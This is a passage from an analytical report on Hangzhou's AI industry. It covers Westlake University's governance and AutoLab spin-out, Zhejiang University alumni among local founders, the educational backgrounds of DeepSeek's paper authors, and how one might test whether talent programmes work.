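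Westlake depends on the state for money and for the right to award degrees, which donors cannot grant. From 2017 it trained doctoral students jointly with Zhejiang University and Fudan, and the ministry did not let it admit its own until 2022. Its undergraduate programme began that year as a trial for students from Zhejiang province.

Governance is mixed in the same way. The president runs the university under a board of trustees, which includes representatives of government departments, according to the Chinese brochure. Westlake University's English brochure mentions scholars, donors and business leaders on the board, but not government. The English text also gives a "University Council" an important part in decisions, a role the Chinese text gives to the university's Communist Party committee. Philip Altbach, a higher education researcher at Boston College, told Times Higher Education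 in 2018 that it was hard to believe the government would allow real autonomy. Westlake probably has more freedom than a public university in choosing staff and subjects, but it is not independent of the state.

### AI at Westlake

Westlake focuses mainly on the natural sciences and medicine, and its researchers often use AI as a tool for work in other fields. None of the eight provincial key laboratories in its Chinese brochure works mainly on AI. The structural biology laboratory uses AI to analyse proteins and look for drugs, and another develops algorithms to help microbes make useful chemicals. A provincial engineering centre works on chips for brain–computer interfaces, which is also BrainCo's field.

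Westlake now does some teaching in AI itself. AI was one of its seven undergraduate programmes in February 2025, and the university has set up its own doctoral field in intelligent information technology.

The Autonomous Intelligence Lab, or AutoLab, is the clearest example of AI research that became a business. Its founder, Yu Kaicheng, worked on basic AI algorithms at Alibaba's research academy before moving to Westlake. The lab studies world models, programs that predict how a physical scene will change. For example, a robot can use one to predict whether pulling a tablecloth will make a cup fall.

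AutoLab makes these predictions in compressed form. The model turns what the robot senses into numbers and learns how those numbers change as objects move or the robot acts. The robot can then choose an action by comparing the numbers each option is likely to produce. This could save a lot of computing, because the robot does not need to draw every future scene or simulate every object. However, people may find it hard to see what the model predicts or why it made a mistake.

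Yu's spin-out, 西湖数智, announced on 5 August 2026 that it had raised more than 100 million yuan in its first investment rounds. Investors included the Innoangel Fund (英诺基金) and a Westlake innovation fund, and the company was preparing another round. It plans to spend the money on data, a computing cluster and research into longer sequences of actions. Its core team includes people who worked at Alibaba, Huawei, Ant Group's robotics business and the carmaker Li Auto. They studied at universities including Zhejiang University, Tsinghua, MIT and EPFL in Switzerland.

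These details come from the company's announcement, which 紫牛新闻 reported in *西湖大学自主智能实验室成果转化迈出关键一步* (2026). The article quotes unnamed experts who praise the deal, but gives no sales figures or test results for the company's technology. Investors clearly think the team is promising, but it is not yet known whether the company's robots will work better than those of its competitors.

### Engineers or scientists?

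The two universities differ so much in size that a comparison of their totals mostly measures size:

| | Zhejiang University | Westlake University |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 70,296 (August 2024) | About 2,050 (end of 2024, estimate) |
| Academic staff | At least 18 researchers in Wu Fei's team alone | 246 faculty in all subjects (February 2025) |
| AI research | A college of AI, a robotics institute and applied models | AI for biology and medicine, and world models for robots |
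| Spin-out announced in 2026 | 云四库, classical texts | 西湖数智, robot software |

The estimate for Westlake is lower than the 2,441 students in its English brochure because the brochure adds up every yearly intake since 2017, including people who had already left. The Chinese brochure lists nearly 1,800 doctoral students at the end of 2024. The difference between the two sets of intake figures suggests there were also about 250 undergraduates.

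The same figures show that Westlake could have supplied only a small number of people to local companies. It had admitted 2,190 doctoral students by the end of 2024, and only about 400 of them, across all subjects, had finished or dropped out. Its first undergraduates, probably about 60 of them, arrived in 2022 and would normally have graduated in the summer of 2026. Even if all of these people had joined Hangzhou AI companies, they would have made up a small part of the industry's workforce. Many of them studied biology or chemistry, and Westlake's stated aim is to train young scientists.

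Westlake has had more effect as a recruiter. By May 2018 it had attracted more than 4,000 applicants for academic posts and hired 40 of them to lead laboratories. Caixin's examples were a neurobiologist from a university in Texas and a diabetes researcher from Harvard, both in their late thirties. Westlake's recruits from abroad are therefore not all senior, and few of the early ones seem to have worked on AI. Zhejiang University also recruits abroad. Five members of Wu's team came through a national programme for young researchers overseas, and the university says it trained another five who later won national awards for young scientists.

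AutoLab is an exception to the picture of a university that brings in scientists and sends out engineers. Yu came to Westlake from a Hangzhou company, and the spin-out then hired engineers already trained at large technology firms. Westlake gave an experienced researcher time and a laboratory to develop an idea, which may be more useful to the city than a few dozen more graduates.

Westlake may also have contributed slightly more than employment records show. Students who trained there under the early joint programmes presumably received their degrees from Zhejiang University or Fudan, so counting company staff by degree would credit those universities instead of Westlake.

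## Where founders and staff came from, and what talent policy changed

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is Zhejiang University's best-known link to Hangzhou's AI boom. He grew up in Zhanjiang, on China's southern coast, and entered the university at 17 to study electronics and communications. He received his master's degree in 2010 with a thesis on object tracking. According to the university, he thanked his supervisor, Xiang Zhiyu, in the acknowledgements for introducing him to machine vision and often guiding him through code line by line.

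Liang then spent more than a decade in finance. He opened an investment firm called Jacobi in 2013 and started the hedge fund High-Flyer with several college friends in 2015 (Lazarus, 2025, *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*). High-Flyer used machine learning to trade shares. It began buying Nvidia chips for AI in 2019, eventually had more than 10,000, and created DeepSeek in 2023.

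Liang got his technical education at Zhejiang University and probably met some of his business partners there. High-Flyer supplied DeepSeek's money and chips. A talent programme may also have helped, but none appears in the usual accounts of how DeepSeek began.

### Three alumni companies or four?

All six Little Dragons started well before the province issued its AI measures in 2025. The entries for Game Science and Unitree are based on general press accounts of their founders.

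| Company | Started | Founders | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manycore Tech | 2011 | Huang Xiaohuang, Chen Hang, Zhu Hao | Huang and Chen: Zhejiang University |
| Game Science | 2014 | Feng Ji and others | Feng: Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Wuhan |
| BrainCo | 2015 | Han Bicheng | Harvard (doctoral student) |
| Unitree | 2016 | Wang Xingxing | Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, then Shanghai University |
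| DEEP Robotics | 2017 | Zhu Qiuguo, Li Chao | Zhu: Zhejiang University |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | Zhejiang University |

The Economist's *Behind DeepSeek lies a dazzling Chinese university* and the university itself both count three companies founded by Zhejiang University alumni. *China's Emerging AI Hub*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives four without naming them. Three is the better count, because the fourth company is probably Unitree, whose founder, Wang, first attended Zhejiang Sci-Tech, a separate university in Hangzhou with a similar name.

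The university's role varies across the three companies and is clearest at DEEP Robotics. The company's founder, Zhu, joined the university's robot football team as an undergraduate in 2006, stayed on as an academic and developed four-legged robots there before selling them. Two of Manycore's founders, Huang and Chen, met in an honours class at the university in 2003, and Huang first learned computer graphics in a professor's laboratory, which he joined in his second semester. DeepSeek has the weakest connection, since Liang founded it 13 years after finishing his degree and after starting a hedge fund.

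Three out of six is also weaker evidence of good teaching than it seems, because Zhejiang University admits some of the strongest students in China, and many of them would have done well elsewhere. University officials told The Economist that a fifth of the students in its special entrepreneurship class start a company within five years of graduating, but students who choose such a class presumably already have some interest in starting one. Alumni have also succeeded outside Hangzhou, including Colin Huang, who built the e-commerce company Pinduoduo in Shanghai.

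### Hikvision's founders

Press accounts generally name Chen Zongnian, Hu Yangzhong and the investor Gong Hongjia as Hikvision's founders, and describe all three as graduates of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, where Feng Ji of Game Science also studied. People sometimes list Hikvision among the companies founded by Zhejiang University graduates, apparently by mistake.

Hikvision's *Board of Directors* lists a doctorate in business administration for Chen, and the company's biography of Hu lists a master's degree in engineering, but neither names the university. According to the biographies, both men worked at the 52nd Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company. Hu was there from 1989 to 2001, and Chen rose to lead the institute.

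China Merchants Securities (2010), which sponsored Hikvision's stock market listing, dates the company's founding to 30 November 2001. Hikvision's founders seem to owe more to a state research institute than to any local university, though Wu Xiaobo, a management professor at Zhejiang University, has served on the company's board.

Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, trained as an English teacher at what is now Hangzhou Normal University, so neither of Hangzhou's two most prominent older technology companies seems to have had a founder from Zhejiang University.

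### Who built DeepSeek's models

Staff are harder to trace than founders, but DeepSeek's papers have long author lists. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) looked up the 223 people listed on the company's first five main papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. It found profiles for 211 of them and institutional affiliations for 201. Of those 201, 111 (55%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had been affiliated with an American one at some point.

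An affiliation is the institution a researcher lists when publishing, so these figures mix places of study with places of work. The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) extended the analysis to seven papers and 356 authors, and the result barely changed. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

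Zhejiang University presumably had links to no more than 10 authors in the first study, or under 5% of the total, because Zegart and Johnston do not name it among the leading institutions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, with its large network of institutes, had links to 53 authors, Peking University to 21, Tsinghua to 16, and Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing to 10 each.

College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* looks for people's degrees on personal websites and professional profiles. Its main list covers the 18 core contributors to R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous, and gives degrees for 12 of them. It also gives degrees for ten other people, some of whom had left the company or worked on other models.

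| University | Authors with an affiliation (of 211) | R1 core contributors with a degree (of 12) | Wider group with a degree (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking | 21 | 4 | 9 |
| Tsinghua | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Zhejiang | 10 at most | 2 | 2 |

The wider group includes the 12 core contributors. Zhejiang University and Tsinghua have the same number of graduates among those 12, but one more from either would break the tie. Peking University has more than either on every count. DeepSeek also has an office in Beijing, so some of its Peking and Tsinghua graduates may never have moved to Hangzhou.

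Some career histories in the OpenAlex data look odd. Zegart and Johnston describe Liang as moving back and forth between China and the United States, which does not match any standard account of his life. They also place Zhenda Xie, another DeepSeek author, at the University of California, Los Angeles and an American optics organisation for eight years. College Towns instead traces Xie to two Chinese universities, with a doctorate from Tsinghua.

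OpenAlex has most likely merged different people with the same name, which happens easily when Chinese names are written in Roman letters. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, reported a similar case in which OpenAlex seemed to have combined an author with a biomedical researcher. Such errors can attribute a foreign career to someone who never left China, so the true share trained only in China may well be higher than 55%.

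The Hoover update also reports that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is poor evidence that China wins back most of its researchers, because anyone who writes papers for DeepSeek has probably already chosen to work for a Chinese company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) used a sample better suited to that question. It tracked the later careers of 675 researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2019, whatever their employer, to study whether Chinese researchers in the United States were going home. Neither study tests whether a talent programme caused anyone to move.

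DeepSeek's staff also do not resemble the people Hangzhou's talent programmes were designed to find. Liang described his team as recent graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year and a handful of people who had graduated a few years earlier, according to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025). The city's talent catalogue of the time favoured people with prizes and titles, and even the province's 2025 pay rule leaves out new graduates. Some of DeepSeek's staff may have received ordinary graduate subsidies, but high-level recruitment schemes probably had little to do with R1.

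### What entrepreneurs credit

Other founders give policy more credit. *杭州：抢占AI高地 厚植创新沃土* (赵, 杜 and 蒋, 2026), published in *China Youth Daily*, the Communist Youth League's newspaper, includes interviews with several of them. One was Zhao Tiancheng, a Hangzhou native who brought a small team back from the United States in 2021 to build AI models for robots. He had worried about persuading colleagues to join him. Binjiang's 5050 scheme helped with research, housing and schools, and many team members moved their families to the city. The company now employs more than 200 people.

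In 2020, Liang Linchao left a job developing humanoid robots in Germany to make exoskeletons, wearable frames that help people walk. Zhejiang University's science park helped him look for money, staff and customers. When his team had shrunk from more than ten people to seven, a fund linked to the university invested enough to keep the company going. His district later gave him a free stand at a trade fair and persuaded him to use it.

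This testimony is the most convincing because the money arrived when the company was in trouble and he can point to what it prevented. But a reporter looking for Hangzhou success stories will not usually meet founders who received the same help and failed.

Several of the companies also came from elsewhere in China. Wang Yang, who makes AI systems for low-altitude aircraft, returned from abroad in 2015 through a talent programme in Shenzhen and moved his parent company to Hangzhou ten years later. He credits efficient officials, support from a Zhejiang University institute and Zhejiang's geography. The AI chip company 中昊芯英 also started in Shenzhen before settling in Binjiang. Datawhale, an open-source learning community, moved from Shanghai, partly because Hangzhou's talent subsidies eased its early costs. These moves benefit Hangzhou, but for China as a whole they mostly shift companies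 between cities.

BrainCo is a clearer example of a company gained from abroad. Han started it in Boston, and Hangzhou offered him money to rent premises before he moved to the city in 2018. For Game Science, the city found office space and kept two buildings empty for three years in case the studio needed them, according to *China's Emerging AI Hub*. Public support seems to have affected where these two companies worked, though it is harder to say that it improved their products.

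The Westlake professor who was moved more by Hangzhou's atmosphere than by its policies was referring to the city's patience. He said at the conference 张 covered that this patience makes people willing to take on long-term work. It is partly a policy, since somebody has to pay for a laboratory while it produces nothing to sell, but he evidently valued it more than grants to individuals.

### Testing whether a programme worked

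Testimony cannot show what would have happened without a programme, but researchers can estimate it by comparing the people the programme chose with similar people it did not support. The best-known study of this kind in China, published by Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang in *Science* in 2023, examines Young Thousand Talents, a national programme that recruited early-career scientists from abroad.

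One study compared scientists who returned under the programme with peers who stayed overseas. Before they returned, the recruits were very good but, as a group, not at the very top of their fields. Afterwards they published more than their peers abroad, mainly as last-named author, who is usually the head of the laboratory. Larger budgets and teams explained the gain.

This result is useful for Hangzhou because it suggests that a talent programme's effect comes largely from the laboratory provided with it. That fits Zhejiang's budget, in which the province spends far more on universities and research platforms than on recruiting individuals. But the study measured academic papers, not companies or AI products, and it did not single out Zhejiang. There seems to be no comparable study of the province's or the city's AI programmes.

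An invented example shows why the comparison group matters. Suppose 1,000 start-ups apply for a grant that has no effect. Of these, 200 are strong and have a 50% chance of success, and 800 are weak and have a 5% chance. Officials are good judges, and 80 of the 100 companies they choose are strong.

About 41 of the 100 winners will succeed, 40 of them strong companies and one weak. About 99 of the 900 rejected companies, or 11%, will also succeed. The programme can then advertise a success rate almost four times as high as theirs, even though its money had no effect. The whole difference comes from selection, and it grows as officials get better at choosing.

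Researchers could use the province's pay rule to avoid this problem. An engineer with six years of experience qualifies as leading talent if she earns 1.01 million yuan, but not if she earns 990,000. People just above and just below the threshold are otherwise much alike, so if those above it were much more likely to be in Zhejiang three years later, the support would be the most plausible reason.

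Employers could spoil the test by raising salaries slightly to get staff above the salary threshold, and people just below it may qualify through another route. Even so, the province presumably holds the records it would need, and it could publish a result by 2028 or 2029. For West Lake Pearl or Binjiang's 5050 scheme, officials could compare applicants they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected.

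### Other explanations for Hangzhou's success

Alibaba is probably the most important alternative explanation to talent policy. It had been in Hangzhou for more than two decades before the 2025 AI measures, and it has trained many engineers and supplies start-ups with computing power. For nearly ten years it has also run a research centre with Zhejiang University that takes on interns and postdoctoral researchers and helps them find jobs in industry. An engineer who trained there could count as a success for either the university or Alibaba, depending on the account.

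Officials would not necessarily disagree. In their slogan about sunshine and rain, companies do the growing, and the city attributes its success to its long experience with the digital economy, much of which Alibaba built. Their best reply is that government helped a private company flourish. Reporting in The Economist gives this some support. Of Hangzhou's 100 largest companies, 82 are private, a high proportion for a large Chinese city, and an investor there praised officials for getting things done without asking for favours. But this supports the case for good administration more than the case for talent programmes.

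DeepSeek owes more to private money than to public money. High-Flyer paid for the chips and the early research. Large-scale state investment came later. In 2026, Liang led a 50-billion-yuan funding round in which institutional investors, including the Chinese government, put in 30 billion, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Liang kept full voting control.

Pay at the leading companies is also well above anything in the talent programmes. College Towns relays a claim that DeepSeek offers promising candidates more than 1.3 million US dollars, about 15 times the most that Hangzhou's draft plan would contribute each year to a senior foreign expert's pay. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that one Chinese robotics start-up advertised a salary of 18 million dollars for a chief scientist. A government top-up is unlikely to decide where such people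 work.

Officials say public money is for companies that private investors overlook. Liang Linchao's exoskeleton company is a good example, as is the city's plan to fund projects on which experts disagree. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that the programmes should matter least to the companies that made Hangzhou famous.

DeepSeek's recruitment from universities in other cities further weakens the case for crediting Zhejiang. Marina Zhang, who studies Chinese innovation at the University of Technology Sydney, told Times Higher Education that DeepSeek's core staff came almost entirely from Chinese universities, and that many had worked on national AI projects at places such as Tsinghua and Peking. By her account, the credit belongs to a national system that includes Zhejiang University.

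Hangzhou officials could argue that a talent policy is meant to attract people trained elsewhere. At the September 2026 conference, Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab argued that the best way to attract talented people is with other talented people, 张 reported. If he is right, early public support could have lasting effects that a count of grants would not measure, because each good recruit makes the next one easier to persuade. Recruits whom Alibaba or DeepSeek attracted with their own money would also make later recruiting easier.

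The number of people who stay may also become a less reliable measure of Hangzhou's appeal. Semafor reports that Beijing is restricting foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, and warns that this could make it harder for companies to keep their best engineers. Under such rules, engineers may stay in Hangzhou because they like the city or because they have fewer chances to leave.
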